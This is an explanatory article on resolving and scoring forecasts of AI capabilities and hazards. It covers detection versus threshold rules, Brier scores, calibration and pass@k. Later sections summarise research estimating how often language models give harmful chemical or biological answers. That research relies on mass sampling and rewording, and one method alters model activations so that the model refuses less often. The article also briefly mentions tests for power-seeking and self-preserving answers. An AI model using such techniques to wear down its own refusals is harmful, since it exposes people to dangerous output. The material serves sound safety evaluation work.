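# How to score forecasts of AI capabilities and hazards: detecting a capability or reaching a minimum level

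## What has to be settled before an AI forecast can be scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often give a probability that some AI system will be able to do something by a given date. To score such a forecast, someone has to decide whether the system could do it by that date, yes or no, and compare the answer with the probability. This is harder to decide for AI systems than for elections or rainfall, because the same system will often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

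Suppose someone forecasts that an AI system will be able to carry out task X by the end of next year. At that date, evaluators give the best available system ten attempts, and it succeeds in three. The forecast came true if one success is enough, but failed if the system has to succeed in at least half of its attempts. Both are ordinary meanings of "able to", so people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

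### Two rules for the same result

A resolution rule is a written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, including which source of evidence to use. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, attach one to every question they put to AI forecasters. One question, posed on 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it. The instructions to forecasters in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting exercises for AI agents, also list the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date. According to these instructions, a forecast of the wrong quantity gets no credit, however good the reasoning.

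Under a detection rule, one observed instance of the capability or behaviour counts as yes. Under a threshold rule, a measured quantity must reach a stated minimum level, written τ. The growth question has a threshold rule. For AI tasks the quantity is usually the success rate, the probability p that one attempt by a given system at a given task succeeds. Evaluators estimate p from K/n, where K is the number of successes in n attempts. A detection rule gives yes when K ≥ 1, and a threshold rule applied to the observed share gives yes when K/n ≥ τ. With three successes in ten attempts and τ = 0.5, the detection rule gives yes and the threshold rule gives no.

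A complete rule also has to set the attempt budget, which is the number of attempts n, along with the time and computing power, that evaluators may use before they decide the question. Under a detection rule, n matters because each attempt is another chance to get a yes.

Elicitation matters for a similar reason. It is the prompting, tools, training and computing power that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes in a summary of research that different procedures can expose different fractions of a model's behaviour. A model that succeeds three times in ten with a bare prompt might succeed six times in ten with better tools, which would change the answer under the 50% rule even though the underlying model was the same.

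Some forecasts concern a hazard, meaning a harmful behaviour or a capability for serious harm, whether or not harm has followed. An AI system helping someone carry out a major cyberattack is a different event from a system becoming able to do so, which can happen in a laboratory with no victim. Detection rules are appealing for hazards because a single instance may be all that a decision-maker needs to know about. A question about whether a system is dependable enough to do a job needs a minimum level.

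"Detection rule" and "threshold rule" are descriptive labels; the literature has no settled names for the distinction. Researchers who test AI agents encounter it constantly. They often run each task several times and report both pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, describes these as measures of occasional and consistent success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which covers business workflows, uses the terms discovery and dependable repeated execution. Pass^k resembles a very strict threshold rule, since a task doesn't count if even one attempt fails.

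The word "capability" is no steadier:

- In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023), a goal counts as reachable if the system reaches it even once in a set of simulations. This is a detection rule.
- *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a success probability that clears zero by a set margin, in order to exclude "lucky guesses". This is a threshold rule, with the margin as its minimum level.
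- *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "capability" for the average success rate across runs and keeps "reliability" for success on every run.

Consistency cannot substitute for a minimum level. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines an agent's outcomes as consistent if it regularly succeeds or regularly fails at the same task, so an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

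### Capability, test result, publication and resolution

A test result, such as three successes in ten attempts, is easy to confuse with what the system can do, what somebody publishes about it, and what the resolver (the person or program that applies the resolution rule) records. Any of these can differ from the others.

A system's capability is its success rate under a stated attempt budget and elicitation, and nobody observes that rate directly. A system with a true success rate of 50% will succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts about 17% of the time, so the result in the example does not rule out that rate. Even if a model fails all 128 attempts, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate at roughly 3/128, or 2.3%. Many published results come from far fewer attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes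 related work for commonly reporting only a first-attempt success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely giving the number of runs.

An event and its publication can have different dates. In the growth question, the second quarter had already ended when the forecasters gave their probabilities, and only the figure was missing. Growth figures come out on a fixed schedule, but AI developers have no such schedule for reporting results. Suppose a company's system first carries out task X in November and the company reports it in March. If the rule requires only that the system could do X by 31 December, the outcome is yes, at least once the report is out, but if it requires a public report by that date, the outcome is no.

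The resolver also has to decide what to record when it finds no report of an event. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, has a language model resolve questions from news articles. The model must accept only explicit evidence and mark a question as unresolvable if nobody has reported the event or the data. Many resolvers would record a no instead. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) think that reasonable for prominent events, such as an American attack on Greenland, because the world would hear about them. It works badly for obscure events. Their automatic resolver gave the wrong answer on whether the US sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list, a question that requires searching the list itself. A capability that a company has tested only internally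 looks much more like an obscure event than a prominent one.

Resolvers also make mistakes. An expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions in the same study and found four wrong, from which Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 4.9%. In two of the four, the resolver should have annulled the question (thrown it out without an answer). Metaculus, a large forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. These figures come from general news and policy questions, so they are only a rough guide to questions about AI capabilities.

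### The Brier score

Once the resolver has recorded an outcome o, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the usual way to score a stated probability f is the Brier score, (f − o)². Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether the outcome is yes or no. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average of the individual scores.

The choice of rule can change the score even when the forecast and the system's behaviour stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gave task X a probability of 80%. Under the detection rule, the outcome is 1 and the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good. Under the 50% rule, the outcome is 0 and the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

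The score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Statisticians now call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, with the outcome supplied by a resolution rule. For a single yes-or-no event, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls a scoring rule proper if no other stated value has a better expected score than the event's true probability, and strictly proper if every other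 value has a worse one.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes and f the one she states. She expects a score of (1 − f)² with probability q and f² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what she states. The term (f − q)² is zero when f equals q and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating what she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she states 70%, 0.25 if she states 90% and 0.30 if she states 100%.

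Scores that look just as sensible can fail this test. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of linear scoring, where a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she expects 0.58 points for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating raises her expected score. For forecasts of a quantity, such as a future success rate, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for whether the quantity reaches each possible minimum level.

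A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to state their honest probability of the event that the resolution rule picks out. An honest AI forecaster can therefore still look overconfident if she has a different event in mind. For example, she may believe that a first success on task X is 80% likely and that success in at least half of all attempts is 30% likely. If she states 80% and the resolver uses the second criterion, her expected Brier score, based on her own beliefs, is (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.21 = 0.46, where lower is better. Had she known which event was meant, she would have stated 30% and expected a score of 0.21.

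### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. Checking it means grouping a forecaster's past forecasts by stated probability and counting how many in each group resolved yes. The table shows an invented forecaster with 100 resolved questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Resolved yes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
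| 30% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The low and middle rows are fine. The forecaster looks overconfident at the high end, where events she called 90% likely happened 70% of the time. Her average Brier score is 0.206, modestly better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Forecasters with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same accuracy, but the average gap between stated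 probability and observed frequency was 11 percentage points for Opus and about 6 for Astra.

A calibration check needs many questions because each question gives only one yes or no, and a 70% forecast that resolves no may have been exactly right. Even the 70% row in the table is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 12 or fewer yeses in 20 such questions about 23% of the time. The 90% row is stronger evidence, since that forecaster would see 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

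Comparing two forecasters also takes many questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates tournaments between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and others whose probabilities contain random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half of the time. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that separating a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. The tournament simulation assumed that questions were independent, but questions about AI capabilities are often correlated, because one new model can settle a dozen of them in the same week. A hundred such questions may therefore provide only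 as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

Adding questions does not help if the rule for resolving them is unclear. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialise. If a 50% rule replaces a detection rule, some of the yeses in the table may become noes, which would lower the observed frequencies but leave the stated probabilities unchanged. The same ambiguity affects forecasts not yet scored. Two people who give task X probabilities of 80% and 30% may hold the same view of the technology if one means a single success and the other means success in half of all attempts.

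## How one success rate becomes a yes under one rule and a no under the other

Both rules start from the same success rate, p. Each further attempt raises the chance of a yes under a detection rule, but only helps evaluators measure p more precisely under a threshold rule.

### From a success rate to an outcome

Assume for now that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A detection rule gives yes in every other case:

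chance of yes under a detection rule = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Under a threshold rule the answer is yes if p ≥ τ, so chance would play no part if evaluators knew p exactly.

If a system succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.98^10, or 82%, so the chance of detecting the capability is 18%. With 100 attempts, the chance of detection rises to 87%. Under a threshold rule with τ = 0.5, the right answer is no regardless of the number of attempts, even though a million attempts would produce about 20,000 successes.

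A system with a success rate of 60% is well above the same minimum level, and ten attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success. But the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The table shows a few other success rates.

| Success rate p | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | p ≥ 0.5? | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | no | practically 0% |
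| 2% | 18% | 87% | no | practically 0% |
| 30% | 97% | practically 100% | no | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | practically 100% | yes | 0.6% |
| 95% | practically 100% | practically 100% | yes | 60% |

The two rules give different results most often in the middle rows, where a system succeeds often enough for someone to notice but too rarely to be reliable.

For a small success rate p, detection becomes more likely than not after about 0.7/p attempts and 95% likely after about 3/p. At p = 2%, that means 35 and 149 attempts. If a detection rule doesn't state an attempt budget, a forecaster has to guess the number of attempts, n, and that guess can affect her forecast more than anything she knows about the system. If n is the number of times the public will use a product in a year, she is forecasting little more than whether p is above zero.

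People often approximate the chance of detection by n × p, which works only when the product is well below 1. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance, produce one occurrence on average, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

In practice, evaluators apply a threshold rule to the observed share of successes, so the result depends partly on chance. With ten attempts, a system whose true success rate is 60% will get fewer than five successes about 17% of the time and receive an incorrect no. With 100 attempts, that error happens less than 2% of the time. More attempts therefore make the answer under a threshold rule more accurate, but under a detection rule they change the event being forecast.

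### Pass@k and pass^k

For a single task and independent attempts, the measures for at least one success in k attempts and for k successes in a row are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k is the detection formula with k as the attempt budget, and pass@1 is p. *One Success Isn't Reliability* credits pass^k to an earlier agent benchmark called τ-bench (unrelated to the minimum level τ). A required value of pass^k implies a minimum level for p. For example, at least an even chance of ten successes in a row requires a success rate of at least about 93%.

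Estimating either measure takes some care. The obvious method is to put the observed success share into the formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, shows that for pass@k this gives answers that are too low on average. The paper's alternative is a counting argument. Suppose K of n attempts succeeded, and imagine picking k of the n attempts at random without replacement. The estimate of pass@k is the share of possible picks that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain nothing but successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets the two side by side:

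estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − K, k)/C(n, k) and estimated pass^k = C(K, k)/C(n, k).

With three successes in ten attempts and k = 3, there are 120 possible sets of three attempts. Thirty-five of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Only one contains all three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. Putting the success rate of 0.3 into the formulas instead would give 66% and 2.7%.

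The counting method needs at least k attempts, and no other unbiased method can use fewer. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this limit from a theorem of Kolmogorov: n attempts allow an unbiased estimate of a function of p only if the function is a polynomial of degree n or less. Pass@k has degree k, so ten attempts cannot give an unbiased estimate of the chance of detection in 100. If a developer publishes only pass@10, a forecaster does not have the figure needed for a question that allows 100 attempts.

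Averaging over a benchmark's tasks causes a separate problem. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that a benchmark's pass@k is the average of one curve per problem, so it can't be calculated from the benchmark's pass@1 alone. Suppose system A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, so it scores 50% at every k. System B succeeds 10% of the time on every task, so it scores 10% on pass@1 and 65% on pass@10. A meets a rule that requires an average success rate of 50% and B does not, but B solves more tasks at least once in ten attempts.

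Real agents seem to partly resemble A, judging by figures from *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. Scores fall by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3, and many models fail to solve roughly half of the tasks even once in three attempts. If every task had the same success rate, a pass@3 of 50% would imply p of about 21% and a pass^3 of just under 1%, a drop by a factor of more than 50. The actual drop is much smaller because success rates differ widely across tasks, with an agent solving some nearly every time and others almost never. A forecast about the whole benchmark is therefore quite different from a forecast about one named task, even at the same average success rate.

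### When attempts are not independent

All of these formulas assume that repeated attempts are independent and have the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explicitly makes this assumption for both measures. Evaluations can violate it in several ways.

The most important problem for capability forecasts is that attempts share a set-up. Suppose a system succeeds at task X 20% of the time with one prompt in ten and never with the other nine. Its average success rate across prompts is 2%. Evaluators who pick a new prompt at random for each attempt will detect the capability in 100 attempts with probability 87%, as before. If they pick one prompt at random and repeat it 100 times, the probability is about 10%, because nine in ten prompts never work. Repeating it 10,000 times would not help. If a question specifies the number of attempts but not the elicitation method, forecasters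 can't tell which probability applies.

Earlier attempts can also change the conditions for later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the estimators above are valid when earlier attempts leave the outside environment unchanged. If an agent deletes a file on its first attempt, it may make success on the second impossible. An agent that keeps notes on what went wrong may instead improve with each attempt, in which case using the first-attempt rate in the formula understates the chance of detection.

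A cruder mistake is to count the wrong thing as an attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes using the number of test cases run on a single program as n in the pass@k formula. A program that passes 3 of 10 tests is one attempt, which usually counts as a failure.

### What a small number of attempts can settle

For three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate p runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result cannot settle whether p ≥ 0.5. If p were at the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. A resolution rule that uses the observed share will still give a no, so a forecaster has to allow for noise in the test as well as predict the capability.

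More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly. With 6 successes in 20 attempts, the interval still includes 50%. With 9 in 30, its upper end falls just below 50%, and with 30 in 100, it runs from 21% to 40%. The number of attempts needed rises steeply when the true rate is close to the minimum level. For example, an interval of plus or minus five percentage points around 50% takes nearly 400 attempts.

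If all n attempts fail, the upper limit on p is the success rate at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving the detection formula, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for p gives roughly 3/n. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses 20 trials per task, so if all 20 fail, the upper limit is about 14%. It falls to about 3% after 100 straight failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

This limit does little to rule out a hazard. If p were at the limit, the next n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. That is a worst case, but even a forecaster who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would put the chance at about half. A laboratory that tests a model 1,000 times without seeing a harmful behaviour has therefore learned little about whether users will see it in their first million queries.

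When a question concerns an average over many tasks, repeating each task removes only part of the error. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates the noise between runs of the same task from the differences between tasks. In its example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of a population of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Suppose evaluators draw 50 of these tasks at random. With one run per task, the standard error of the measured average is about 6.7 percentage points. Ten runs per task reduce it to 4.1, but no number of runs can reduce it below 3.7, because another 50 tasks could contain a different mix of easier and harder ones. If the question names a fixed benchmark, the choice of tasks adds no error, and enough runs can make the remaining error as small as needed.

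### PassUntil

An early attempt to measure very small success rates came from research on "emergent abilities", skills that small language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones acquired suddenly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, suspected that the small models had success rates above zero that ordinary tests were too coarse to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, rather than making a fixed number of attempts. If this takes n samples, the estimated success rate p is r/n. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped sampling at a large number such as 100,000.

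The maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed result most probable, is r/n, but it is biased. With r = 1 and a true rate of 2%, it would average about 8%, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. With r = 2, the average falls to 3.8%.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the smaller ones to predict the results of the largest. On a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. This was the most accurate of the four predictions from their most refined method. The error was about 3% on the same problems in the second series and 19% on a film-title puzzle. On all eight tasks of another type, their standard curve did not fit or they had too little data to tell. Some of the smallest models produced no correct answer to those tasks in 100,000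 samples.

The result of a detection rule depends heavily on how many samples are drawn. In a pilot experiment, four small open models gave at least one correct answer in 10,000 samples to most questions that were supposedly far too hard for them. A rule that counted one success in 10,000 would have credited these models with abilities that researchers at the time described as absent. Hu and colleagues note that the method does not suit multiple-choice questions, where guessing soon produces a correct answer.

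Later researchers mostly looked for ways to predict capabilities with less computation than mass sampling. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, observe that the PassUntil results stop at 2.4 billion parameters, well below the sizes where emergence is most prominent. They describe later methods that predict performance from a model's training loss, from simpler proxy tasks, or from how a small model behaves after extra training on the task. The training-loss method had a relative error of 5% for models of 7 billion parameters and 10% for models of 13 billion. All of these methods predict a level of performance, so they suit threshold rules. Forecasting whether something rare will happen at least once requires information about the extremes, which averages do not contain.

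### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, asked how a developer could use a test of about 1,000 queries to forecast what a model would do over the far larger number it receives after release. They start from the idea that each query has its own probability of producing a given harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries.

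They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- The worst query's probability is the largest of the n individual probabilities.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a level τ. This is a threshold rule applied to each query, which counts only if it produces the behaviour routinely.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each query once. This is a detection rule. Because each query has its own probability, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

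All three depend on queries too rare to appear in the test, so the method has to extrapolate. It does so in five steps.

1. Measure the probability p of the behaviour for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that scored at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, this is 1/1,000 for the highest and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
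3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share: ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative because high scores are rare.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and read off the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially and so looks straight on a logarithmic scale. They chose it over the other two by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training. The assumption is plausible, but it can only be checked against the results for a given behaviour.

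Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%, and that the fitted line passes through both points. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by 1.5. If the line continues, −ln p falls to 3.1 after the next tenfold increase and 2.0 after the one after that. The highest probability would then be about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and about 13% among 100,000.

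The same line gives the other two quantities. At τ = 0.1, about one query in 51,000 exceeds the level, so a deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one or two. At τ = 0.5, about one in 47 million does, so the deployment would almost certainly include none. But at least one occurrence is still close to certain, because the thousand riskiest queries alone would produce about five on average. The same test data on the same model therefore leads to a confident yes under the detection rule and a confident no under a 50% rule.

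### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing power, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, which they could calculate without sampling answers.

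The baseline for comparison is a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and estimates the extremes from that curve. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query's probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
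| At least one occurrence (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method did better on all three, by a wide margin on the share of queries above a level. It underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is. But an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the extreme-value forecasts tend to overestimate the risk.

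The errors are still large in absolute terms, since an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Larger test sets reduced the error. At a deployment size of 10,000, it fell from 2.2 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

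A smaller experiment is closer to the questions that forecasters answer. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the substance's key word, instead of using one fixed sentence. They looked only at cases where none of 100 test queries had reached a probability of 50%. Their forecasts of whether the worst query in deployment would exceed that level were right 75% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. For these forecasts, the average error in the worst case was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline, but such answers may not match behaviour in realistic settings.

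None of this tests calibration. The forecasts of the worst query's probability and of the behaviour frequency are single numbers with no stated uncertainty, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to add. Checking calibration would require ranges (for example, "90% likely to lie between 1% and 20%") and a count of how often the true value fell inside them. The aggregate risk is itself a probability, so somebody could score it against yes-or-no outcomes, but they compared it with the simulated true probability.

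Forecasts that are wrong by the same factor can also add very different amounts to the expected Brier score. If the true chance of an occurrence is 0.05% and the forecast is 1%, the forecast is too high by a factor of 20 but adds less than 0.0001 to the expected score. If the true chance is 4% and the forecast is 80%, the forecast is too high by the same factor but adds 0.58.

The models are also several generations old, and the largest deployments were small by commercial standards. More importantly, the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails, so the worst query after release could be much worse than the line predicts.

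### Measuring the small probabilities directly

Relying on one fixed sentence is a weakness because a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the probability that a model gives any harmful answer to a given query.

Their method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, draw answers from this altered version, and have another language model judge which are harmful. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, divided by how likely the altered model was. Suppose 200 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was on average 0.00025 times as likely to produce them. The estimate for the original model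 is 200 × 0.00025/500, or one in 10,000. If they had drawn 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have found no harmful ones 95% of the time.

The method's estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10,000 answers per query, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The brute-force estimates are uncertain when the rate is low, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

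Brute-force runs by Angell and colleagues also show how much the result under a detection rule can change with the number of attempts allowed. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round refusals. They counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer, first using the single answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then using 10,000 random samples.

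| Model | Single answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Someone who forecast that Llama-3.1-8B would answer fewer than 5% of the requests harmfully would have been right under one budget and badly wrong under the other. The numbers in the right-hand column are probably somewhat too high, because the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would give a false yes on 63% of requests that had no harmful answers.

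Small changes in wording also changed the estimates. The researchers had another model produce 25 innocent rewordings of each request, then re-estimated the probabilities. In one case, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the highest of the 25 rewordings. 10,000 brute-force samples could not confirm a starting figure that low, but shifts of several powers of ten were common, so the probability for one exact query is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

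Angell and colleagues move from single queries to a deployment by calculating the chance that the worst of n new queries has a probability above τ. If F is the share of test queries at or below τ, that chance is 1 − F^n. This is the detection formula with p replaced by the share of queries above τ, the minimum level. If one query in 1,000 is above τ, a deployment of 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one such query.

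This forecast gives the probability of a yes-or-no event rather than a single number for the worst query, so a Brier score could assess it. The evidence for it is limited so far. The researchers split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the remaining 70%, and found that the predictions closely matched the results across a range of levels. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the queries being predicted were similar to those already tested. The set standing in for deployment was also only a little over twice the size of the test set. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

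## What missed, false and late detections do to calibration

A resolver can follow a clear rule exactly and still record the wrong outcome because the test missed a capability, detected one that was absent, or detected one only after the deadline. These errors usually lower the recorded frequency of capabilities, so a well-calibrated forecaster tends to look overconfident.

### From true to recorded frequencies

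Suppose the events in a group of questions, such as "some system can do task X by December", all have the same true probability, p. This is the probability of the event, not the success rate of one attempt. The test's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it reports a capability when the capability is present. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it reports a capability when the capability is absent.

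There are two ways to get a recorded yes. Either the capability is present (probability p) and the test finds it (probability s), or the capability is absent (probability 1 − p) and the test reports it anyway (probability f). Adding the two gives the recorded frequency of yes:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

The formula assumes that the test's errors depend only on whether the capability is present, not on the forecast. A capability that is present must be equally easy to find whether the forecaster called it 20% or 80% likely.

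Suppose that s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

| Forecast and true frequency | Present and found | Absent but reported | Recorded yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 2.5% | 32.5% |
| 80% | 48% | 1% | 49% |

Events that she called 80% likely did happen 80% of the time, but they were recorded as happening only 49% of the time, so she looks badly overconfident. Events that she rated at 1% were recorded as happening more than 5% of the time, so she seems to have underrated them. With these values of s and f, missed and false detections cancel out at a probability of about 11%.

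A single recorded outcome can also be weak evidence about the truth. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formulas for the probability that a positive or negative test result is correct. For example, a test might detect 60% of events and falsely report an event in 5% of the cases where none happened. If an event was 80% likely and this test found nothing, the probability that it happened is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.19), or 63%. If an event was 1% likely and the test reported it, the probability that it happened is only 11%.

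### Scores reward forecasting the detection

The Brier score rewards forecasters for giving their true probability of what the resolver will record, which here includes the test's errors. In the last row of the table, q is 0.49. By the earlier formula for expected scores, the honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.346, while a forecast of 49% has a better (lower) one of 0.250. The test errors cause this ranking. If the resolver knew the truth, the 80% forecast would do better, with an expected score of 0.160 against 0.256 for the 49% forecast.

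Some AI forecasters have allowed for this by predicting that laboratories would not publish a result. That is sensible if the question is about publication, but the forecast will mislead a reader who takes it as a statement about the technology.

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since nobody sees every tornado. Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, notes that observers certainly missed some when John Finley was issuing tornado forecasts in the 1880s, so the official count was too low. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the general problem. When observations contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations, so a forecaster who predicts the truth less well can score better. Changes in the quality of observations over time can also hide real changes in forecasting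 skill. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) says that specialists already knew of the issue but that nobody had strongly emphasised it before Ferro.

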